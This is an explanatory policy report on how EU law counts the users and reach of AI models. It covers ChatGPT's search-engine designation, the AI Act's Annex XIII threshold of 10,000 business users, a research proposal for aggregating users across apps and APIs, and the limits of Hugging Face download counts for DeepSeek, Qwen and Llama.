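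Compliance will be expensive. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million (from a research centre of the technology industry association CCIA) to €260 million a year (from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung). These are rough figures for large platforms, and a chatbot's costs may differ.

### After the designation

OpenAI counted 185.6 million ChatGPT search users for the six months to September 2026, its first figure since the designation. That is well above the 119 million users the Commission lists for Bing and about half of Google Search's 364 million. As of 6 November the Commission still listed ChatGPT at 159.1 million and recorded no request for information or other enforcement step against it.

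No court challenge by OpenAI had become public by early December 2026. OpenAI published its own user count, so it would find it difficult to dispute the numbers as Zalando did. A challenge would more plausibly concern whether ChatGPT is an intermediary or which of its functions the decision covers. Without a challenge, the Commission's first formal questions to OpenAI may be the earliest sign of how broadly it interprets the decision. A penalty would take longer; the Commission fined the shopping site Temu two years after designating it in May 2024.

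Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the search engine label makes it more conceivable that OpenAI could become a "gatekeeper" under the EU's separate competition rules for large platforms.

ChatGPT is the only chatbot on the Commission's list. The list has no entries or separate user figures for Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, although the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT seems to apply to any chatbot that searches the web. The Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could also come under the Act as part of a service it had already designated. That could cover AI answers inside Google Search or Bing, but a separate Gemini or Copilot app would probably need its own user count and designation.

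## Business users and end users in the EU AI Act

The Digital Services Act regulates ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Act regulates the models behind such services. The AI Act sets its own user threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Passing that threshold does not by itself put a model in the Act's stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission would have to decide that separately, and no such decision had become public by early December 2026.

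### How reach can put a model in the stricter tier

Article 51(1) of the AI Act sets out two ways a model can fall into the stricter tier. Point (a) covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning frontier-level abilities, which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a), using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include reach.

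According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks only if its model meets point (a). Passing 10,000 business users does not trigger this duty. Instead, the Commission must take up the case itself or act on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of outside experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, who must be independent of AI companies. An alert needs the support of a majority of members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models, then has two weeks to decide whether to follow up, for example by requesting information or evaluating the model. A third of members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, which may be the panel's best way to obtain user numbers.

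The rules on alerts are poorly suited to concerns about reach. The European Commission's *Article 90* page says an alert can be issued if a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or if it meets the conditions of Article 51. But Article 52(4), which governs designation, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. Experts who knew only that a model had 10,000 business customers would therefore also have to identify a specific danger. This probably matters little in practice, since the Commission can open a case without an alert.

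Annex XIII, as reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lists seven criteria. Five cover the model's parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The annex presumes such an impact when a model "has been made available to" 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU. Point (g) is "the number of registered end-users", with no threshold. The annex does not weight the criteria or set how many a model must meet. The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

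A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only for reasons that have arisen since then. It could presumably also go to court.

### The separate tier that negotiators dropped

Reach had a much larger role in the drafts. In autumn 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, was trying to settle how the Act should treat general-purpose AI. Its note of 17 October, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), outlined basic duties for all foundation models (the term then in use) and extra duties for "very capable" ones, identified by training compute. It also proposed separate duties for general-purpose AI systems "used at scale".

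A system would have counted as used at scale if it had 10,000 registered business users "(i.e. developers)" or 45 million registered end users. Both numbers were in square brackets, which usually means they were not yet settled. They match the user thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's gatekeeper law. Companies above either number would have had to assess and reduce risks and let vetted outsiders test their systems for weaknesses. A company could have asked for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption.

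The presidency considered the count "straight-forward" for systems that companies reach through an API, but accepted that a method was still needed for systems that developers download as a software library. It also suggested another measure of reach, the number of high-risk applications built on a model. Providers of those applications would have named the underlying model when they registered, so the figure would not have depended on the model's developer.

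Industry objected within a week. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, said using specific metrics was neither practicable nor flexible. Nearly all its detailed criticism concerned training compute, which it said had no bearing on a model's risk, and it barely discussed the user counts. France, Germany and Italy went further and opposed the tiers altogether. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023).

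The presidency's next proposal, in a Council of the European Union note of 28 November 2023, applied the user threshold to models instead of systems and dropped the figure of 45 million. Either reach or capability alone could have placed a model in the stricter tier. A model with 10,000 business users would have entered the tier unless its provider showed that it posed no systemic risk. The provider would have had two weeks to report passing that threshold.

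Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. An unofficial copy of the provisional text, Algolia's *AI Act*, no longer includes reach as an independent ground but keeps the threshold of 10,000 as one item in the annex.

| | October 2023 outline | November 2023 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | AI systems | Models | Models |
| Business users | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| End users | 45 million | Not counted | Counted, but with no level |
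| Effect of passing 10,000 | Extra duties, unless exempted | Stricter tier, unless rebutted | Presumption on one of seven criteria |
| Company must report it | Left open | Within two weeks | No |

It is unclear why user reach lost its automatic effect. Industry's dislike of fixed numbers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training compute, the number industry criticized most, kept its automatic effect. The final Act even lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 FLOP in the November draft to 10^25.

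### Who counts as a registered business user?

Businesses are worth counting as well as people because a flaw in a model that 10,000 companies build on can appear in 10,000 products at once. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts this "vertical" spread of a model into other companies' products with the "horizontal" spread of risks among a platform's users.

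The October outline fitted this purpose because it equated business users with developers. The final text has no such explanation, and the Act does not define "registered business user". A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff may count the same as a software company that builds the model into an app for hospitals. It is also unclear whether a freelance translator with a free account is a business user, or whether a customer who gets the model through Amazon's cloud is registered with the model's developer, Amazon or both.

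The move from systems to models made registered business users harder to count, because a business registers with a provider or a service and rarely with a single model. Suppose a provider offers ten models through its API to 40,000 registered business customers in the EU. One is a small model for sorting email, which only 200 customers use. All ten models pass the threshold on release if "made available to" means that customers could use a model, but the email model falls far short of it if the phrase means that customers actually used it.

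The ordinary meaning of the words favours the first reading. The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, counts business users who were active during the year. Annex XIII also sets no period. Its test is whether a model "has been" made available to 10,000 businesses, so the presumption would probably still apply even if most of them later closed their accounts.

User counts are usually slow to reach a threshold, but a count based on availability can reach it within hours of a model's release if the provider is established. If every new model passes the threshold immediately, however, the count doesn't measure how much businesses rely on any of them.

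Point (g) counts registered end-users, so it leaves out anyone who uses a chatbot without an account. By contrast, the Digital Services Act counts a person after one visit, registered or not. An open-weight model that people download without registering could have no registered business users or end-users.

### Is 10,000 a useful number?

The EU has more than 30 million enterprises, so 10,000 business users is about one in 3,000 of them. The 45 million end users in the October outline were about one in ten of the EU's population. Measured as a share of each group, the end-user threshold was about 300 times as high as the business-user threshold.

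Large providers almost certainly have more than 10,000 business users in the EU. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers worldwide, and OpenAI announced a million two months later. Anthropic would have been below the threshold then only if fewer than about 3% of its customers were in the EU, and OpenAI only if fewer than 1% were. Both companies have grown a great deal since.

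The number is therefore unlikely to distinguish one major provider's model from another's, though it might distinguish an established provider from a start-up or a specialist supplier. A low threshold can still be useful as a first filter, which is how Koessler and colleagues would use compute, but only if it brings models to the regulator's attention. This one does not, because nobody has to report passing it.

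Counting only companies that have built products on a particular model and used it in the past year would be far more selective. It would also be closer to what the presidency seems to have meant by "developers".

### Can reach be enough on its own?

The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it reaches 10,000 business users, but this is only part of the test. The Commission must also consider the other criteria and judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a widely used model with unremarkable capabilities could ever meet this standard.

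The best evidence that reach alone could place a model in the systemic-risk tier is Recital 111 in the European Commission's text of the Act, which puts an "or" between high-impact capabilities and market impact through reach. The Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly traces systemic risks to the most advanced models or to "other models that have an equivalent impact".

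But the same sentence of Recital 111 also states that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities". Recitals help interpret the articles of an EU law but do not override them. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to" the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The definition mentions reach, but only as one way such a risk can have a significant effect on the EU market.

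Hacker and colleagues conclude from this definition that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. Which risks the definition covers depends largely on the word "specific". If a category of risk had to exist only in the most advanced models, hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk only had to come from abilities that advanced models have, such as writing text, a weak model's errors and biases could count too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this broader reading, but they reluctantly settle on a middle one, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Their main reason is that the Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

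Suppose a free chatbot runs on a three-year-old model, has 60 million users in the EU, and gives the wrong deadline in 1% of its answers about voter registration. If the newest models make this error equally often, the chatbot may mislead far more people than a new model with few users. On this reading, however, the error is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, because the risk is no greater in the most advanced models. That excludes much of what worried Röttger and colleagues in their study of reach for the Joint Research Centre (2025), namely slight biases repeated across millions of conversations.

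Hacker and colleagues think this outcome is a mistake in the law. They point out that people have used image models well behind the frontier to create sexualised pictures of others. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic-risk status because a competitor releases a better one, even though the first model's risks and uses haven't changed. They propose defining systemic risk without reference to the frontier, and then deciding openly which providers should carry the extra duties. Legislators might base that decision on a compute threshold, a benchmark score or company size.

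Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) read the Act more broadly in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3 designs proteins, and they put the training compute of its openly available version at about 10^24 FLOP. They argue that Article 51(1)(b) would still let the Commission designate it, because Annex XIII names biological sequences as a relevant type of input and output. (They doubt that ESM3 will qualify as a general-purpose model, since the Commission's guidelines use language generation as a criterion.) Their argument supports designation below the compute threshold but not designation for reach alone, because ESM3 is at the frontier of its own field.

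Some of the confusion comes from the drafting history. In the November draft, point (a) covered capabilities and point (b) covered reach, and the regulator could add models with "capabilities or impact equivalent to" either. Negotiators then deleted the point on reach but kept the words "or impact". In the final text, an impact must therefore be equivalent to capabilities, the only thing point (a) covers. The "or" in Recital 111 looks like another remnant of the earlier draft. The November draft was also inconsistent, since it made reach a separate ground while defining systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

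Hacker and colleagues have the better argument on the wording of the definition. However, their reading gives "or an impact" little effect, and courts usually try to give every phrase some effect. A plausible compromise is that reach can be the deciding factor for a model close to the frontier but below 10^25 FLOP, while a clearly weaker model is excluded however many people use it. If the Commission designated a model for its reach alone, the provider would have serious grounds to challenge the decision in court.

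### Reach in the Code of Practice

Outside experts wrote the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Under the Code, providers consider reach after classification, when they work out which risks to assess.

According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code first sets out the essential features of a systemic risk, taken from the Act's definition. It then lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. These include dependence on reach, how quickly harm arises and how hard it is to reverse. So a provider should take a risk more seriously if it grows with the number of users, but doesn't have to measure that number against any threshold.

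The Code also treats four specified risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation probably depends most on reach, whereas a weapons risk can come from a single user. Discrimination and false information are not on the list, although a provider may identify them through the Code's more general process, which covers risks to fundamental rights.

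This creates a mismatch with Annex XIII. If the Commission put a model in the stricter tier because it has many users, the provider could follow the Code and still spend most of its effort on risks that have little to do with user numbers.

### No known designation so far

The Commission has done little to make the reach criterion usable. In February 2026 it listed its priorities for secondary legislation under the Act in an internal note, which MLex saw. It had "de-prioritised" work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), though it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption during the year. A review of the compute threshold remained a priority. The term "registered business user" will stay undefined unless the Commission clarifies it in secondary legislation or guidelines, or a court interprets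 it.

The scientific panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, when the rules for models began to apply, until it gained full powers in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, two months before that period ended (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The panel has the full 60 members, and its remit includes classifying models (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026).

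Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission could use its powers to demand the customer numbers that point (f) requires, but it would first need a reason to look at a particular model.

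Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission did not appear to have published a list by early December 2026. It could have designated a model under Annex XIII without announcing it, but this seems unlikely given the low priority it gave to work on the criteria.

The compute threshold also leaves the Commission with little need to designate models under Annex XIII. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the level in the November 2023 draft, a widely used model trained with 5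 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to belong in the stricter tier. To place it there, the Commission would have to show that the model had high-impact capabilities or designate it under Annex XIII, where its business customers would be considered.

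## A proposal for counting the users of a model across apps and APIs

To place a model in the stricter tier because of its reach, the Commission would need to know how many people use it across all the apps that contain it. No single company has this number. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six outside studies on classifying AI models. In one of them, Röttger and colleagues proposed a way to assemble the number. Their proposal does not state the Commission's position.

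### Who counts as a user, and why

Röttger and colleagues count only direct users of a model, including developers who send requests through an API and office workers who upload documents for analysis. They leave out people who merely encounter AI output, for example in a feed that AI has arranged. Almost everyone online encounters such output, so counting them would make the reach of every major model practically unlimited and the number useless to a regulator.

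The proposal also leaves out where people use a model. A model that helps run a hospital or a power grid may pose serious risks even with very few users, but the proposal treats that as a separate problem.

Their concern with bias explains why they count users separately for each model. Besides political slant, their examples include a model that repeats gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, treats American customs as the norm, or misleads people about climate change. If a slanted model changed the vote of one user in 1,000, it would change two votes with 2,000 users and 20,000 votes with 20 million. Ten models with two million users each might do less harm in total, because their slants could partly cancel out. (They would not cancel out if all ten had learned the same slant from similar data, and a count for each model would miss that.)

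Such harm comes from ordinary use, whereas the dangers of frontier models more often involve deliberate misuse. Evaluators would therefore need tests that look for a consistent slant across thousands of harmless answers instead of one dangerous answer. Most of the duties in the draft Code of Practice that Röttger and colleagues examined seemed general enough to cover this kind of harm.

The definition of reach does not fully match this view of risk. If one editor uses a model to write news summaries for two million readers, the model gains one user, although any slant in the summaries reaches all two million. Excluding those readers makes counting possible, but the count then measures only one of the ways a model can influence public opinion.

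The AI Act's definition of systemic risk may also exclude biases that older models share. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission can accept a company's argument that its model poses no systemic risk and still designate the model later under Annex XIII, which leaves some room to consider the model's reach.

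### Monthly reports from every company that serves a model

Under the proposal, a person counts as a user of a model after sending it more than N requests within a period T. Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T. They don't specify N but want it to be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users.

Every company that makes a model available to users would report three monthly figures for that model: the number of registered users who sent more than N requests through an app or website, the number of IP addresses from which unregistered visitors did so, and the number of API accounts that made more than N requests. An IP address identifies an internet connection, not a person, so someone who uses a phone network and home broadband may be counted twice, while a family that shares one connection may be counted once. Röttger and colleagues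 prefer counting API accounts to counting API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself, because one customer can create many keys. They also reject counting requests, because a single customer can send a great many.

An API account may belong to one researcher or to an app with millions of users, so the API figure alone can be far too low. The proposal would therefore require the app's owner to report too. The regulator would then add up each model's figures across all companies.

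The proposal has two thresholds. A company would have to report once its general-purpose models together served a certain number of users, probably in the thousands. The regulator would treat a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk only if the model had far more users, probably in the millions. Röttger and colleagues base the reporting threshold on users instead of revenue or staff because a small company can serve many people. They suggest adjusting it to cover, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest providers. Since nobody knows how many providers there are or how many users each has, reporting could start several months before the regulator fixed either threshold.

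They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands to cover hundreds of companies. That estimate looks too low, because the proposal also covers private tools, such as a chatbot on a company's internal network. Any bank, hospital group or ministry that gave a chatbot to several thousand employees might have to report every month. A higher threshold for internal tools would avoid most of this reporting and hardly change user totals in the millions.

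### An example with 15.5 million users

Suppose people can use one model in four ways, and all the figures are for the EU in the same month.

| Where people use the model | Who reports | Reported users |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's chat app | Developer | 12,000,000 |
| A cloud company's API | Cloud company | 40,000 accounts |
| An outside app built on that API | App owner | 3,000,000 |
| A chat site run by another host | That host | 500,000 |
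| Total | | 15,540,000 |

The outside app is one of the 40,000 API accounts. Someone who looked only at the API would therefore count its 3 million users as one. (Those 40,000 accounts would still be enough for Annex XIII's presumption of high market impact if a quarter of them belonged to registered businesses in the EU.)

The total may also miss people. Suppose 2,000 of the other API accounts belong to small apps with 1,000 users each. Those apps serve 2 million people, but if each app is below the reporting threshold, the total would include only the 2,000 API accounts.

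Overlap causes the opposite error. If everyone who used the API, the outside app or the other host also used the developer's chat app, only 12 million different people used the model, and the total is 30% too high. If nobody used more than one of them, the total is right, except that it counts the outside app itself as a user. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect of double counting to be negligible. In this example, it doesn't change whether the model passes a trigger of 10 million, but it could for a trigger of 15 million, because the real number of people falls below that if more than 540,000 of them appear twice.

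The error can grow as companies build the same model into more products. The user counts of five apps with 4 million users each would add up to 20 million, but if the apps all had the same users, only 4 million people would be using the model. To remove duplicates exactly, companies would have to share users' identities with one another or with the regulator, which would sacrifice a lot of privacy for a more accurate count.

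Surveys could help to estimate the overlap. Röttger and colleagues reject them as the main way to measure reach because people rarely know which model version they use, and because reach changes so quickly that the regulator would have to question a large, representative sample across the EU every month or so. The regulator could still run an occasional survey of which apps people use together, despite these objections. If the regulator found that 60% of the outside app's users also used the developer's chat app, it could subtract about 1.8 million from the total.

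### When the developer replaces the model

Röttger and colleagues treat dated versions of a model as separate models, which can leave many users uncounted. Suppose N is five, and the developer replaces version A with version B halfway through the month. Half of the chat app's 12 million users send eight requests each, spread evenly over the month, and the other half send 40. The lighter users send four requests to each version, too few to count for either, so each version has only 6 million users in the chat app. Even if the other 3.54 million users all counted for both versions, each version would have 9.54 million, below a 10 million trigger that the model would have passed without the change.

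The European Commission avoids most of this problem by defining a model more broadly. Under its guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the same developer later makes from that run. If version B is an update of version A, the regulator would combine their requests and count all 12 million people.

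But if version B comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model, and its count starts at zero. In a chat app this delays the count by only a few weeks, since the developer can move everyone to the new model at once. The delay matters more for designation, because the model might no longer be in use by the time the Commission had received the monthly figures, heard the company and made a decision.

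The broad definition would also require developers to publish a list of which versions come from the same pre-training run. The owner of an outside app knows the name of the version the app requests, but may not know whether two versions share a run.

The rule is different when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider under the AI Act only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), this test never applies to the original developer's own updates.

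### Claude on Amazon, and Siri

The proposal works fairly well for a simple chain. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting models. Without Anthropic's help, Amazon can count the accounts that use each model, and the owner of an app built on Bedrock can count the app's users. If Microsoft built an OpenAI model into its office software, it could also count the users itself, because it would have their accounts and know which model it had chosen.

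Siri AI, Apple's new version of Siri, is much harder to fit into this proposal. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models" (Google, 2026). In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Apple says the five resulting models were "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

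These statements leave it unclear whether Siri's users should count towards Gemini. Under the AI Act, a company can be the provider of a model that someone else developed for it, if it puts the model on the market under its own name. On that reading, Apple is the provider, and Siri's users don't count towards Gemini. But if Apple adapted a finished Gemini model using less than a third of the compute used to train the original, Google might still be the provider, and Siri's users might count towards Gemini. Federighi's statement doesn't rule this out, because a model can differ from everything Google sells and still come from the same pre-training run as one of Google's models. If the concern is bias, it makes sense to count the users of models from the same pre-training run together, since the models may share some of the same slant.

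It is just as unclear whether Apple has one model or five. Apple has two models that run on its devices and three that run on servers, including one for images. It says all five "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised. If that foundation was a single large pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines would probably treat them as one model, but Röttger and colleagues' approach would give five separate counts.

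Apple has also designed its servers so that a request carries no information that identifies the person or the device, according to its *Private Cloud Compute*. A relay run by another company hides the IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without linking it to anyone. The servers therefore cannot count registered users or IP addresses, the two units that the proposal uses for apps. They might be able to count requests, but a million requests could come from a million people or from 10,000 frequent users.

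Google could not fill the gap, even though the most demanding requests run in its data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same privacy rules apply there and Apple keeps control of the software. Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, which uses a relay to separate users from their queries. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system's security.

Requests that the phone handles itself never reach a server. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who host a model purely for their own use, because they expect too few of them to matter. That reason does not apply to a model that comes with the phone. Apple could probably solve both problems by having each device count its own requests and send an anonymous signal once it passed N. This would count devices, so someone with an iPhone and a Mac would be counted twice.

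The new version of Siri would add few users to an EU count for now. Apple limits it in the EU to Macs and the Vision Pro headset, and blames the Digital Markets Act for its absence from iPhones and iPads (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, 2026). In early October, van Genabith reported an estimate by the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman that the delay would last about five more months at best (*Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, 2026).

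### Services that choose a model for each request

A single product can also rely on several models. Siri, for example, can send a simple request to a small model on the phone and a complex one to a large model in the cloud. Other services can do the same with models from different developers, and the user may never know which model answered.

The user counts therefore depend heavily on N. Suppose a service has 20 million users who each send 12 requests a month, and it splits each user's requests evenly among four models, so that each model receives three. If N is two, each model has 20 million users, but if N is five, none has any. The company would have to report in both cases, because the reporting threshold combines requests to all models, but at N = 5 its report would show zero users for every model.

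A better rule might take everyone who sent more than N requests across the whole service and count them as users of every model that answered at least one of those requests. This would overstate the reach of a model that answered only a few requests, but for a first check on which models deserve closer examination, that seems a smaller mistake than recording no users for a service with 20 million.

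### Who would have to report?

The companies in a chain know different things, so the proposal divides the work among them.

| Company | Does it know the users? | Does it know the model? | What it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own app | Yes | Yes | App users |
| Company selling API access | Only its own customers | Yes | API accounts |
| Owner of an outside app | Yes | Usually, by version name | App users |
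| Owner of a service like Siri | Not from its servers | Yes | Users, if it finds another way to count them |

The AI Act does not currently require any of them to send such reports, because user numbers do not trigger the duty to notify the Commission. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act would permit a duty to report user numbers.

Part of the difficulty is that the proposal uses "model provider" for any company that makes a model available to users. The AI Act uses the term only for the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. When another company builds that model into a product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the other company takes on the duties for the AI system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The outside app in the example has 3 million users, but its owner has no duties as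 a model provider, so the Commission would probably need a new legal basis to demand monthly figures from the owner.

Developers could instead use their API contracts to require app owners to send them the figures. App owners might object, since a developer with its own chat app is often a competitor and could learn how fast their business was growing. Reporting directly to the regulator, as Röttger and colleagues propose, avoids this problem.

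Direct reporting would also reduce the temptation to undercount. Under the Digital Services Act, a company reports the user count that determines its own duties. Under this proposal, the app owner would report users but any extra duties would fall on the developer, so the app owner would have less reason to keep the figure low. The benefit is limited when most people use the developer's own app, as in the example, where 77% of the total still comes from the developer.

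The developer could face extra duties because of user counts reported by companies it does not control, covering people it has no direct contact with. It would need some way to challenge the total, but the companies' individual figures may be trade secrets. The regulator could show the developer the total for each type of access and have an independent auditor check the individual reports.

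## Downloads and derivatives of open-weight models: DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at mathematics and programming. About a week later, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. R1 probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the AI Act does not presume that it belongs in the stricter tier.

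Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per active parameter per token (a short piece of text) in the training data. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) states that R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which R1 is built, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. For R1 to reach the threshold, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3's own training.

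Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an article in Out-Law, which is published by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He added that the compute threshold should change over time and that the AI Office could designate models "based on capabilities". The article described it as highly likely that the Commission would consider "a mainstream app like DeepSeek" for designation even if it was below the threshold.

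Regnier relied on capability, while Out-Law seems to have relied on popularity. R1 is not a test of whether popularity alone would be enough, because the model was also close to the frontier. A top app-chart ranking is also weak evidence of reach, because it reflects recent installations rather than how many people kept using the app or how many of them were in the EU.

DeepSeek can count the users of its own app, but not the people who use copies of its R1 model elsewhere. The main public evidence about those copies is the download count on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models.

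### What a download count records

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder that may hold dozens of files. To avoid counting one download dozens of times, it usually counts only requests for one small file that most programs need, such as config.json, which describes the model's structure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts, including a "HEAD" request, which retrieves information about a file without downloading it. For models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, Hugging Face instead counts requests for every model file.

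The standard figures do not remove repeat downloads by the same user. These hypothetical cases show how far downloads and users can differ:

| What happens | Downloads counted | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| A test system loads the model 500 times a day for 30 days | 15,000 | 0 |
| Someone copies a whole repository of ten GGUF files | 10 | 1 |
| Someone fetches the parameters but not config.json | 0 | 1 |
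| A company downloads the model once and builds it into an app | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Lambert and Brand point out that a company, including a cloud company, may save a model on its own machines and never download it again. Hugging Face's download counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of open-model traffic by January on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by many companies. It had no comparable share of Hugging Face downloads.

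Automated software inflates download counts. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps programs compare texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 "likes" from users, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

By default, Hugging Face shows a model's downloads over the past 30 days. It also offers an all-time total, which should never fall. But in June 2026 the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10%. A user reported this in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), and Hugging Face staff replied that it was a known issue.

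Small models get far more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run and more common in automated tests. By May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million. A legal threshold of 50 million downloads would have covered Qwen3-0.6B but not DeepSeek-R1.

Lambert and Brand correct for size with a "relative adoption metric":

RAM = D / C

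The metric divides a model's downloads a set number of days after release by the tenth-highest download count among leading models of similar size at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.09 after 60 days, when the tenth-highest count was 1.5 million, so it had about 6.1 million downloads. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 20.31 after 180 days. The metric identifies models that are unusually popular for their size, but it doesn't measure how many people use them.

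### Studies of downloads and derivatives

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of downloads. Some of the team work at Hugging Face, and the study uses the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The main rankings also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because much of that traffic comes from outdated software.

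Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14%. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats had over 22%, so counting only downloads from developers' own pages would miss many downloads of their models.

Other methods give China a much larger share of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% for the past year. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models, found that Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, or 56%. Growth explains part of the difference, but Longpre and colleagues also include image and speech models, and their national ranking puts individuals and online groups in separate categories. A law based on downloads would have to specify in detail how to count them.

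The ranking of the leading model families depends on the measure. *State of AI* (2026) counts the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used, while *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models appear in scientific papers.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads by early 2026 | 942 million | 476 million | 128 million |
| OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 | 5.6 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 14.4 trillion |
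| Share of 2026 papers that used a single model family | 22.0% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

DeepSeek ranks last by downloads but first by tokens, probably because its main models are too large for most people to run themselves. Those users go through a hosting company instead, whereas many Qwen models fit on an ordinary computer.

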